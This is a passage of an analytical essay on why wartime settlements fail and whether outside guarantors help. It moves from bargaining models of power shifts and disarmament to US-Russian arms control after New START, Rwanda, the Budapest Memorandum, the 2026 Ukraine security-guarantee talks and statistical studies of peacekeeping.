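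The model does not explain some other wars. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the model implies rising states should keep the peace and wait while their power grows. Yet Germany and Japan, which they class as rising states, went to war in the Second World War.

### Disarmament as a shift in power

The settlement itself can also shift power. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

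Powell's mechanism also covers surprise attacks because, as Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, a state that does not strike first gives its opponent the advantage. Holding back therefore has the same effect as a sudden loss of power.

Walter's rebels, who must disarm to make peace, face a shift of this kind. Suppose they have a 50 per cent chance of winning while armed and a 10 per cent chance after disarming. With the same $1,000 stream and $100 cost of war, fighting is worth $400 to them while they are armed and nothing once they disarm, so the government would then not have to give them anything. They would refuse to disarm even if the government let them have the stream's whole $100 for that year, because fighting on is worth more.

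This version of Walter's argument explains why sincere people on both sides may fail to make peace. It also shows that her conclusion depends on the rebels losing much of their strength in a single step. A country can't easily adjust its economic growth to reassure a rival, but negotiators can decide how quickly and in what order the two sides disarm.

### Small steps, bonds and buffer zones

Fearon points out in a footnote that bargaining over strategic territory leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer of land would abruptly change a state's military chances, which is a restrictive condition. If the parties can trade land in small enough pieces, neither has to make a concession that would leave it helpless.

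However, small steps do not protect the weaker side's share in the long run. In the slow-rise example, B avoids a war and is well paid for three years, but it still ends up with $20. To keep an even split, the two sides have to stay equally strong by making matching cuts, as the two armies that each disband one of their ten brigades a month would.

That scheme is weakest near its end. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the remaining brigades. If one army secretly keeps a single brigade at the start, it has ten against nine and a 53 per cent chance of winning. If it is still hiding that brigade when the other side disbands its last one, its chance is 100 per cent. Matching cuts can therefore be self-enforcing only down to a certain level. To go lower, the parties need better inspections or some other protection. Alternatively, each can keep a few forces.

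States can also offset a shift in power with concessions of another kind. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation this way. When one state gained territory, it was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reason to attack it before it grew stronger.

Another remedy is a bond, something valuable that a party loses if it cheats. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a bond worth more than 2 makes both players keep the deal, as would a fine of that size. Bonds can also help when cheating might win for good. If w, the chance that cheating wins, is 0.6, cheating is worth 35.6 and keeping the deal is worth 30, so the cheater must stand to lose at least 5.6. But if the rival holds the bond, a cheater who wins can take it back. The cheater then loses the bond only in the 40 per cent of cases in which cheating fails, so the bond must be worth at least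 14.

Whoever holds a bond may also be tempted to invent a violation in order to keep the bond. The parties can reduce this risk by exchanging bonds, or by choosing assets that matter much more to the owner than to the holder. If they instead deposit the money with an outsider, the outsider must be honest but does not need military power.

A buffer zone works by lowering an attacker's chance of winning. In the earlier example of two states dividing $100, where war cost each side $20 and whoever struck first won 80 per cent of the time, no division could keep the peace. Suppose both states pull their troops back far enough that an attacker has to cross open ground in full view, and its chance of winning falls to 65 per cent. An attack is then worth $45, so both prefer an even split. Any arrangement that brings the attacker's chance below 70 per cent would do, so a buffer zone does not have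 to make an attack hopeless. But if only one side has to give up defensible ground to create it, the zone may cause the kind of power shift that the parties were trying to avoid.

### Does high compliance show that enforcement is unnecessary?

States keep most of their treaties most of the time, and few treaties have a guarantor. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took this as a reason to put less emphasis on punishment. They argued that states usually break treaties because the wording is ambiguous or they lack the means to comply, and that help and discussion work better than sanctions.

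In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in reply that compliance is high largely because states sign treaties that require little of them. They measure an agreement's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement brings larger gains but usually also makes cheating more tempting, so it needs stronger punishment.

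The threshold formula illustrates their objection. A shallow treaty might give each party 1.5 for complying, 1.6 for cheating, and 1 if the treaty collapses. States will keep it if δ is at least 0.17. A deep treaty might give 5 for complying and 13 for cheating, with the same 1 for collapse, and states will keep it only if δ is at least 0.67. Two states with a δ of 0.6 would therefore sign and keep the shallow treaty but never sign the deep one. Their perfect compliance record would not show whether the deep treaty could hold without an enforcer.

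The objection is a good reason not to conclude from a count of treaties that the problem is solved. But it supports the case for guarantors less than it may seem to, because the parties themselves can impose the punishment that a deep agreement needs. They need a guarantor only when they cannot make their own retaliation strong or quick enough.

Depth is also hard to measure, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Arms control between Washington and Moscow comes closer to a test than most cases, because the stakes were high, no outsider could have enforced the limits, and the last treaty has expired.

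### Arms control between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting strategic nuclear forces in 1972. One froze the number of missile launchers, and the other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might hope to strike first and survive the response, so by limiting its defences each side helped preserve the other's ability to retaliate. To verify compliance, both countries relied mainly on satellites, and they promised not to interfere with each other's.

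The most serious violation of the ABM Treaty shows how this worked. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could wait because one radar was far from enough to give the Soviet Union a winning first strike, and satellites had found it before it was finished.

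Other agreements ended when a party chose to leave. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. The 1987 INF Treaty was a fairly deep agreement by most standards, since it eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles and allowed inspections inside both countries. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaching it. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

That left New START, signed in 2010. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty's means of verification ended well before those limits did.

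| Period | Numerical limits | On-site inspections | Exchange of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 to early 2020 | In force | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 to early 2023 | In force | Stopped during the pandemic | Yes |
| 2023 to February 2026 | Russia suspended participation but pledged to respect the limits | No | No |
| Since 5 February 2026 | None | No | No |

In March 2023 a senior Russian diplomat announced that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Yet both governments said they were still observing the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Their word is weaker evidence than an inspector's report, and President Trump later said the treaty was being "grossly violated". But neither government formally abandoned the limits in those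 three years, despite the war in Ukraine and the loss of inspections.

Large reserves help explain why they could take that risk. Interfax's *Ядерный арсенал США на февраль 2026 года оценили в 3,7 тыс. боеголовок* (2026) reports a Federation of American Scientists estimate that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in February 2026 and about 1,930 more in storage as insurance against technical or political surprises. The estimate includes tactical bombs in Europe, which the treaty did not cover, and counts bomber weapons differently from the treaty, so it does not prove a violation. If Russia had secretly added a few hundred warheads, the United States could have put some of its stored warheads back on missiles, and it could have retaliated even without them.

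Those reserves also support Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection. A treaty that left each side able to destroy the other, with spare warheads in storage, required much less than disarmament. It still had value if it saved both sides the cost of an arms race. But its record is weak evidence of whether the two sides could have kept a deal to cut to, say, 50 warheads each, where a hidden stock of 100 would have mattered far more.

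When New START was about to expire, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (Africanews, 2026) says negotiators agreed that new talks should start quickly. The two militaries also agreed to restore high-level contacts.

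In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that Trump turned down Putin's offer and that by December no negotiations were under way with Russia or China. In October, however, Trump had said that the United States was already discussing reductions with both, though Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026) notes that he gave no details. When he met Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet for early disarmament talks among the three countries, RT's *Рябков* (2026) reports.

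It is too early to tell how much New START's limits restrained the two sides. If neither builds up over the next few years, that could mean that the treaty had required little of them. It could equally mean that each still fears starting a race that the other would join, in which case the restraint is self-enforcing even without a treaty. A rapid build-up on both sides would suggest that the treaty had constrained them more than its critics thought, although new worries about China could also cause one.

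American officials gave China as the main reason for letting the limits expire. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China because its stockpile was growing so fast. Fox News cites a projection of about 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030, compared with roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia. China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller. Its growth made a two-sided limit less valuable to Washington even if Moscow kept every term, and threats of retaliation between the two parties could not change that. A guarantor that punished violations could not have preserved the limits either, because once the treaty expired, both sides could exceed them without violating it.

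## Whether the guarantor's own promise can be believed

A guarantor's promise to fight for someone else's agreement is also an international commitment, and the guarantor may regret it when the time comes. No court can make it send soldiers. If commitments between states need a guarantor, the guarantor's own promise seems to need one too, and so on without end.

A guarantor's promise needs no further guarantor if the guarantor would rather act than stand aside. Suppose an outside power would lose 10 by intervening and gain 4 by saving the agreement. It will stay out unless it would lose more than 6 in some other way by doing so, for example because its other allies would stop trusting it. If it would, the guarantee is self-enforcing, as a treaty between two well-armed rivals can be. A guarantee therefore moves the commitment problem to a party that may find it easier to solve. Britain in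 1979, for example, had an army and a reputation to protect, while a disarmed rebel army can't punish anyone.

The parties cannot rely on the guarantor's word alone. A government that expects its promise to deter every violation also expects never to have to act on it, so promising seems to demand little. If a party violates the agreement anyway, the guarantor faces the full burden of acting. Governments that would never fight can therefore be almost as willing to promise as governments that would.

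### What makes a guarantor credible

Walter's three conditions for a credible guarantee are an interest in the outcome, enough force and the will to use it, and a visible sign of resolve. As evidence of interest she lists colonial ties, strategic interests, investments and alliance loyalties. But a state with these ties to a country may not care about the agreement itself. Russia had the greatest interest in Ukraine of the three outside powers that signed the Budapest Memorandum, and it was the one that attacked. Syria kept soldiers in Lebanon until 2005, largely for its own purposes. A neutral outsider is less likely to abuse its position but may not care enough to fight. Partiality does less harm when only one side is vulnerable, because a guarantor that favours that side has more reason to defend it.

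Walter writes that a guarantor needs at least as much military force as the side it may have to punish. The Commonwealth troops in Zimbabwe were far weaker, so she must mean the forces that a guarantor could bring in later. How quickly they can arrive then matters as much as their size, because an army that arrives after the cheater has won must reverse a victory instead of preventing one. Ample force is also poor evidence that a guarantor is willing to use it. The United States could do enormous damage to Russia, but it might hesitate because Russia could do the same in return.

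A signal of resolve is informative only if a government that did not intend to fight would avoid sending it. Walter suggests stationing a large force, using a smaller one as a tripwire, or getting approval at home in advance for further action. Thomas Schelling made the classic case for small forces in *Arms and Influence* (1966). The Western garrison in Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but its soldiers could have died there, and their governments would then have found it hard not to respond. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), doubt that small forces deter a determined attacker, who may hope to complete the conquest before the guarantor's reinforcements arrive.

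Walter counts even 500 soldiers as a credible deterrent because, she argues, withdrawing them early would damage the guarantor's reputation. She quotes President Clinton on the risk to American "credibility with friends and allies" when he was under pressure to pull out of Somalia in October 1993. But in the same speech he announced that the troops would leave by the end of March, and they did. So a government can value its reputation and still decide that the harm from protecting it would be too great.

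### How likely the guarantor must be to act

A guarantor does not have to be certain to act in order to deter. Let G be what a party gains by cheating, compared with keeping the deal, if the guarantor stays out. Let L be what it loses if the guarantor acts. If the would-be cheater puts the chance of action at q, cheating is worth

(1 − q)G − qL

This is zero or less when

q ≥ G/(G + L)

With the payoffs used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, cheating on a cooperative partner gains 2. If intervention would leave the cheater 6 worse off than cooperating would, the threshold is a probability of intervention of 2/8, or 25 per cent. A guarantor can therefore deter cheating even if it probably won't intervene.

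The threshold changes a great deal with the stakes:

| Situation | G | L | Chance of action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, moderate punishment | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Small gain, ruinous punishment | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| Small gain, late or feeble punishment | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Lasting victory, moderate punishment | 18 | 6 | 75% |

A guarantee's power to deter depends on how likely the would-be cheater thinks the guarantor is to act. An intention to fight cannot deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defence perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war after all. Historians dispute how much the speech mattered.

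The party that is about to disarm has a different calculation to make. Suppose fighting on is worth 1 to it and a lasting peace is worth 3. If the other side attacks and the guarantor comes to the rescue, it is back to 1. If the guarantor stays away, it faces a catastrophe worth −20. Suppose also that it sees an even chance of attack. Disarming is then worth

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × [q − 20(1 − q)]

which reaches 1 only when q is about 90 per cent.

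A 25 per cent chance of intervention is enough to deter an attack, but the exposed party may still greatly fear one because it does not know the other side's G and L, or how likely the other side thinks the guarantor is to act. If it put the chance of attack at one in ten, it would need the guarantor to be only about 14 per cent likely to help. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, observed the same gap in NATO. He thought a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, but that it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans.

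A guarantee can therefore be strong enough to make a deal last but too weak to get the exposed party to sign it. One solution is to leave that party better able to defend itself. If it kept enough arms to raise its payoff when attacked and abandoned from −20 to −2, the required 90 per cent would fall to 33 per cent.

### When protection makes the protected reckless

A firmer guarantee can also create moral hazard, the insurers' term for the tendency of insured people to take more risks. A protected government may likewise provoke its rival or refuse reasonable compromises, because the guarantor will bear part of the burden of a war.

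Suppose a government gains 2 from a provocation if its rival backs down and loses 6 if the rival fights, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival fights. On average the government would lose 1.2, so a sensible government holds back. If a guarantor's help would cut the loss from war to 2, the government would gain 0.4 on average, so it has reason to go ahead.

In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), Alan Kuperman argued that the hope of Western intervention encouraged rebellions in Bosnia and Kosovo that provoked violent retaliation. The claim is hard to test, because people under threat may rebel without any hope of rescue. Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds studied a broader record in *Defense Pacts* (2011) and found that states with defence pacts were less likely to become targets of military disputes and no more likely to start them. Moral hazard may be rare,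 or governments may decline to protect the allies they consider reckless.

Guarantors can also limit what they promise. South Korea's president wanted to reunify the peninsula by force when the US Senate approved the 1953 treaty with his country. The Senate recorded that the United States had to help only against an external armed attack. Such conditions are hard to apply because someone must decide who started a war, often while it is going on. Every condition that discourages recklessness also gives the guarantor a possible excuse not to help, which makes it harder to offer the exposed party anything like 90 per cent certainty.

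### How often allies keep their word

Few peace agreements have had a guarantor whose promise was tested, but military alliances offer a longer record. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell, in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), studied wars between 1816 and 1944 and found that allies honoured their commitments about 75 per cent of the time. Earlier research had put the figure at 27 per cent. Much of the difference arose because Leeds and her colleagues read the treaties to check whether each ally had promised to act in the war in question. A state that had promised help only against one enemy, for example, did not break its promise by staying out of a war with another.

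In *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann used revised data, extended the period to 2003, and found a lower rate. States kept their commitments about 50 per cent of the time over the whole period, with a rate of 66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards. So roughly nine points of the gap between the two studies come from changes to the data on the earlier wars, and about 16 come from adding the later ones. For defence pacts, which most resemble a guarantee, the overall rate was about 41 per cent.

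None of these rates comes close to 90 per cent, and the post-war rate would fall just short of the 25 per cent threshold in the first example. But wars are a biased sample of promises, because attackers prefer victims whose allies look unreliable. If 60 of 100 guarantors have a 90 per cent chance of acting and the other 40 have a 20 per cent chance, the average is 62 per cent. But if attackers can tell the two groups apart and challenge only the less reliable one, researchers will see guarantors act in 20 per cent of wars. This bias may have grown after 1945. NATO's European members had some of the firmest promises in the world and did not have to call on them against a Soviet invasion.

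Because of the bias, the 22 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how NATO, for example, would behave. It is more relevant to a new guarantee that an adversary already doubts.

### Rwanda

Rwanda's government and the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army, signed the Arusha Accords in August 1993. They agreed to share power and merge their armies, and asked for a neutral international force to provide security throughout the country and help find illegal weapons.

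In October the UN Security Council approved a smaller task, authorizing about 2,500 peacekeepers to contribute to security in the capital, Kigali. Two days before the vote, American soldiers had died in a battle in Somalia, and the US government was reluctant to support another African mission. The force arrived slowly and lacked equipment.

On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeeping force in Rwanda, reported to UN headquarters in New York that an informant had described secret arms stocks and preparations to kill Tutsis. The informant also said that extremists planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw. Headquarters told Dallaire not to raid the arms stocks.

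Killing soldiers in a tripwire force is supposed to draw the guarantor into the fight, but Rwanda's extremists reportedly planned to kill Belgian soldiers to drive Belgium out. On 7 April 1994, the day after unknown attackers shot down the president's plane, Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium withdrew its contingent, and two weeks after the murders the Security Council voted to cut the UN force to 270. Over about a hundred days, the extremists and their followers killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsis.

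An independent inquiry for the UN, led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson (1999), blamed a lack of resources and will. In Walter's terms, the countries behind the mission had little interest of their own in the accords, sent too little force, and gave signals of weakness. The peacekeepers' presence also did little to raise L, since their superiors discouraged them from using force except to defend themselves.

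Judged by troop numbers alone, the mission would count as at least a moderate guarantee under Walter's 1997 definitions, and therefore as one that failed. One could instead say, as with Chad in 1979, that there was no guarantee. But if scholars decide whether a guarantee existed only after seeing whether the guarantor kept its promise, no guarantee can ever be counted as having failed.

Rwanda also shows that the people in most danger may not be the ones who signed the agreement. The RPF had not yet disarmed, and by July it had won the war. Tutsi civilians had no army of their own and almost no protection besides the peacekeepers.

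### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine only assurances, although it is often cited as proof that guarantees are worthless. The outside powers "reaffirm" a commitment or obligation in five of its six numbered paragraphs. Most of these predated the memorandum. The UN Charter, for example, already prohibited Russia from attacking Ukraine.

The fourth paragraph of the Budapest Memorandum, on seeking help from the Security Council, covers an act of aggression or a threat of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". A narrow reading of this excludes an ordinary invasion. In any case, Russia could veto Council action. The sixth paragraph commits the signatories to consult if questions arise about the other commitments. Ukraine invoked it in March 2014. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris, but Russia declined to join them.

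The Budapest Memorandum added almost nothing to what Russia would lose by attacking, and it did little to give the United States a lasting reason to help. Washington's main aim was to remove the nuclear weapons from Ukraine, and it had achieved that once the last warheads left in 1996. A guarantor is a poor protector if its interest ends once the protected party has kept its side of the deal. Russia's attack is good evidence that such assurances may not hold against a much stronger neighbour.

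### The Ukraine talks of 2026

Ukraine's leaders have spent much of 2026 trying to get a firmer promise. The Coalition of the Willing, a group of mostly European countries that support Ukraine, made its main offer on 6 January in the *Paris Declaration* (2026). Coalition members would help monitor a ceasefire, keep arming Ukraine, and send a multinational force once the fighting had credibly stopped. They also agreed to finalize binding commitments to support Ukraine if Russia attacked again. These commitments "may include" military means, but also intelligence, diplomacy and sanctions, so a government might be able to meet its commitment without fighting.

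According to *The Paris Declaration* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, France and Britain reportedly pledged up to 15,000 soldiers between them, and President Macron said they would stay far from the front. Such a force would be much larger than the Commonwealth contingent in Zimbabwe but would face a much stronger army.

The American part of the offer shrank before publication. European Pravda's *US commitment to aid Kyiv against renewed Russian aggression removed* (2026) describes how a draft committed the United States to support the multinational force if it came under attack, but the final version kept only "the proposed support of the US". The United States did not sign the declaration, which OSW concluded cast doubt on the verbal assurances of the American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner.

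European governments have since tried to show resolve. In July the leaders of the Coalition of the Willing announced in *Determined to accelerate progress to peace* (2026) that the force was "ready to operate" and would hold exercises. Yeni Şafak's *Lavrov says Moscow ready to receive European representatives on Ukraine* reports that the exercises were set for 9 to 22 November and that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, criticized them. Exercises show that troops could deploy, but they are weaker evidence that governments would let those troops fight Russia, because a government with no intention of doing so could hold the same exercises.

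On 10 November, before talks with Russia in Abu Dhabi, American, Ukrainian, European and NATO representatives declared that any peace agreement must include credible guarantees, as The New Voice of Ukraine reported in *EU, US and NATO stress Ukraine security guarantees after Abu Dhabi meeting* (2026). NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, later said that practically everything about the guarantees was done and that the hard part was the ceasefire. But the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg points out that the joint statement had described the framework as still under development, and the two days of talks ended without a truce.

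The gap between the allies became clearer around the coalition's meeting in Berlin on 19 November. The leaders of Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine called for robust, legally binding guarantees coordinated with the United States, according to Anews' *Germany, France, UK, Ukraine urge Russia to agree to winter energy ceasefire* (2026). Kushner said that President Trump was ready to consider an arrangement modelled on Article 5, NATO's collective defence clause. But American negotiators had privately ruled out sending troops or setting up bases in Ukraine, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in The Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026).

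President Zelensky wants to know who would defend Ukraine and how. "This has to be on paper," he said. He also wants the commitments to last for decades, beyond Trump's term. An American official told The Kyiv Independent that Washington prefers to put the commitments in the final peace deal, which would leave Ukraine to negotiate the rest of the deal without knowing exactly what protection it would get.

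Written duties would help, but NATO's Article 5 lets each ally decide what action is necessary, including whether to use force. Much of its credibility comes from the American troops in Europe and the years the allies have spent planning and training together. A copy of the clause without the troops would be much less believable. It might still deter Russia if the Kremlin saw even a modest chance of American intervention and feared the result, but it would be less likely to reassure Ukrainians.

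How much reassurance Ukraine needs also depends on what else it gives up. American negotiators have asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from Donbas, its heavily fortified eastern region, in exchange for joining NATO. Without those defences, Ukraine would be worse off if its allies failed to come, so it would need to be surer that they would. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has called Ukrainian membership unacceptable. He also rejected NATO-style guarantees and any form of "quasi-membership", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Pushes Back Against U.S. Idea of NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026).

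Russia's objections matter because the coalition's guarantees take effect only after a ceasefire, and Russia can keep European troops out of Ukraine by continuing the war. Putin told the American envoys that European troops would be unacceptable even after a ceasefire, Fakti.bg reports. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that plans for a European contingent amounted to keeping the causes of the war in place, according to *Kremlin says Europe hindering Ukraine peace prospects* (2026). The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said on 9 November that any guarantees would have to be acceptable to Russia, which gives Russia a say in how strongly others may protect Ukraine against it.

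A defensive guarantee should do Russia little harm if it intends to keep the peace, so its resistance is a reason for suspicion, though not proof that it plans to attack again. Russian leaders may fear that Western troops would stay for good, or that protection would make Ukraine bolder. Rejecting the force publicly also helps Russia bargain, and one American official told The Kyiv Independent that Putin seemed more willing in private to "consider" an Article 5-like arrangement. If so, he may accept only a version too vague to restrain him. Zelensky's chief of staff, Kyrylo Budanov, says that Russia's resistance grows as the mechanisms become clearer, according to Fakti.bg's *Breakthrough in the Talks?*.

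The allies have become more specific since Berlin, at least in private. On 30 November Zelensky discussed guarantees in Kyiv with General Alexus Grynkewich, the commander of US forces in Europe. Zelensky wrote afterwards that for the first time they had gone through specific options "jointly confirmed by the American and European sides" (Mediafax, *Zelenski anunță discuții cu SUA și NATO despre garanții concrete de securitate*, 2026). He also said he was preparing to talk to Congress. Congressional approval would make the commitments harder for a later president to abandon, and would be a stronger signal than an envoy's word.

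The next day Kushner said that the two countries were "moving closer to a shared vision" of post-war security, according to Meduza's *Trump envoy Jared Kushner says the U.S. and Ukraine are moving closer* (2026). He and Witkoff then met the British, French and German national security advisers in Washington. Fakti.bg's *Witkoff and Kushner Discussed Ending the War with Three Countries* reports that as of 4 December they had announced no specific guarantees and no date for another round of negotiations.

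## What the statistics on guarantees and peacekeeping show

To see whether guarantees help, researchers can compare past ceasefires that had outside help with those that did not. Walter's 17 sets of talks were too few to rule out that guarantors had chosen the easy cases. Later studies cover more cases, but most examine only how long peace lasts once the fighting has stopped.

Most of these studies use survival analysis, a method common in medical research for studying how long something lasts, including cases that have not ended yet. The result is usually a hazard ratio, which compares the risk of war at any given time with and without some factor. A ratio of 0.5 means half the risk, and 2 means double.

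Caroline Hartzell, Matthew Hoddie and Donald Rothchild applied the method to a few dozen negotiated settlements of civil wars in *Stabilizing the Peace After Civil War* (2001). According to Caplan and Hoeffler's summary in *Why peace endures* (2017), settlements lasted longest after long wars, in countries that had been democratic, when threatened groups received territorial autonomy, and when a third party gave a security guarantee. But Virginia Page Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), describes the guarantee variable as third-party involvement, which includes peacekeeping missions. The result therefore does not show whether settlements lasted because a third party promised to fight or whether another kind of outside presence was enough. It also does not cover wars that ended in a truce or a victory.

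### Peacekeepers and the selection problem

Fortna includes those other endings. Her sample is 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars that began after 1944, followed to the end of 1999. She counts any deployment of international personnel to keep the peace, even a few unarmed observers, but not promises that nobody acted on. War resumed at nearly the same rate with peacekeepers (16 of 41 cases, or 39 per cent) as without them (31 of 74, or 42 per cent).

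The comparison is fair only if peacekeepers are as likely to go to hard cases as to easy ones. Suppose that 50 of 100 ceasefires are easy, with a 20 per cent chance of failing without peacekeepers, and 50 are hard, with a 60 per cent chance. Peacekeepers always halve the risk, but they can cover only 50 ceasefires.

| Where the guarantors go | Failures with a guarantor | Failures without one |
|---|---|---|
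| 40 easy cases, 10 hard | 7 of 50 (14%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| 25 easy cases, 25 hard | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| 10 easy cases, 40 hard | 13 of 50 (26%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

The guarantors are equally effective in every row, but they appear to prevent nearly three-quarters of failures in the first row and almost none in the last.

Fortna finds that the real pattern is closer to the last row, at least for missions that depend on the parties' consent. Peacekeepers deployed after about 78 per cent of the wars that ended in an informal truce, 60 per cent of those that ended in a treaty, and 11 per cent of those that one side won. A clear victory usually makes for a more stable peace because the loser is unable to resume fighting, so peacekeepers were mostly absent where peace was easiest to keep. Leaving out the victories changes the result even without advanced statistics. Among the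 post-Cold War conflicts without a clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 without UN peacekeepers and in 8 of 23 with them.

Fortna then controls for ten features of each case, including how the war ended, how long it lasted, how many people it killed and how developed the country was. With these controls, the presence of peacekeepers is associated with a 68 per cent lower risk of another war (a hazard ratio of 0.32) in the decade after the Cold War, when most of the missions took place. Her standard error implies a 95 per cent range of about 0.11 to 0.96 for the hazard ratio, so the true effect could be very large or close to nothing. The calculation separates eleven influences using at most 20 resumed wars, but a common rule of thumb is to have about ten such events per influence. Over the whole period since 1947, the estimated fall in risk is only 32 per cent, and chance could easily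 explain it.

Controls also correct only for differences that researchers have measured. Dwyer argues that outsiders are more likely to offer a guarantee when they believe the parties prefer a settlement to more fighting, and Fortna does not control for that belief. The UN may take on harder cases than average but still favor those where it believes the parties want to settle. Its record could then overstate how much peacekeeping helps, even after Fortna's adjustments.

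### A larger sample

Caplan and Hoeffler study 205 periods of peace between 1990 and 2013. They count armed conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths a year, while Fortna's data include only wars with at least 1,000 in total. About half of the periods of peace lasted twelve years, and UN peacekeepers were present in only 34. With controls, UN missions have a hazard ratio of 0.58, but it is not statistically significant. Caplan and Hoeffler conclude that there is little evidence that the missions stabilize peace, and they contrast this with Fortna's positive result.

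The two results are more similar than they seem. For UN missions alone after the Cold War, Fortna estimates a hazard ratio of 0.51, which is only marginally significant. Both estimates suggest that the risk of war falls by 40 to 50 per cent, but neither is precise enough to rule out no effect by the usual standard.

Caplan and Hoeffler's newer data also cannot include any peace shorter than a year. They therefore miss collapses as quick as two in Fortna's sample, a ceasefire in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, that lasted 51 days in 1993, and another in Liberia that lasted 52. Yet Walter's theory implies that a guarantor matters most in the first months, when fighters are giving up their weapons.

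Some of their narrower results fit her theory well. Without a UN mission, peace after a settlement is 2.7 times as likely to break down at any given time as peace after a victory. With a mission, it is 44 per cent less likely to break down than after a victory. Missions mandated to help disarm fighters and return them to civilian life are associated with a 69 per cent lower risk, as one would expect if disarmament is the dangerous step.

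But only 20 of the UN missions followed settlements. Caplan and Hoeffler also tried about ten ways of measuring the UN's role, and the disarmament result barely passes the usual test of significance, so it could be due to chance. They also suggest that the UN may have helped negotiate the settlements it later sent troops to support, in which case mediation would explain part of the result on settlements.

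### Promises and deployments

In *External Intervention in Civil Wars* (2022), a doctoral thesis at King's College London, Craig Harvey tries to measure the effect of a promise by itself, which neither of the previous studies does. Harvey uses two definitions of a guarantee. The first follows the usual practice and counts a promise to protect one of the parties. The second requires a guarantee to be credible, on the view that a promise alone is unlikely to reassure people who are about to disarm.

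Harvey's data cover civil wars that began between 1940 and 2007. *External Security Guarantees and Their Impact on Civil War Termination* adds a survival analysis of every peace agreement between 1976 and 2008. The thesis concludes that a promise is less effective than deploying forces with a mandate to intervene and protect the parties.

The logic of deterrence would suggest this, since troops on the spot make intervention more likely and quicker. But deployed forces can also look better than promises because settlements that collapse before troops arrive are counted as having only a promise. Suppose outsiders promise to send troops to support 20 settlements. Five collapse in the first two months, before anyone arrives. Troops reach the other 15, of which three fail later. The failure rate is then 20 per cent with troops and 100 per cent with only a promise, even if the troops had no effect.

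Researchers can avoid this error by counting each mission only from the date it arrives. Fortna does so for her estimate of a 68 per cent fall in risk. For her higher estimate, 84 per cent, she also credits missions with peace that lasts after they leave, which is reasonable because a mission that leaves a stable country behind has succeeded. The lower estimate is safer, though, because the higher one also includes the time before peacekeepers arrived as if they were already there.

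### Ceasefires between states

At first sight, peacekeeping between states has an even worse record. *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) examines 48 ceasefires between pairs of states from 1946 to 1997. Another war eventually broke out in over half of the cases with peacekeepers and in a fifth of those without.

Peacekeepers were more common after wars that ended in a draw. None went in after the most lopsided victories, such as North Vietnam's over South Vietnam, where one state disappeared or the winner replaced the loser's government. Once Fortna controls for such differences between wars, the risk of another war is more than 85 per cent lower when peacekeepers are present.

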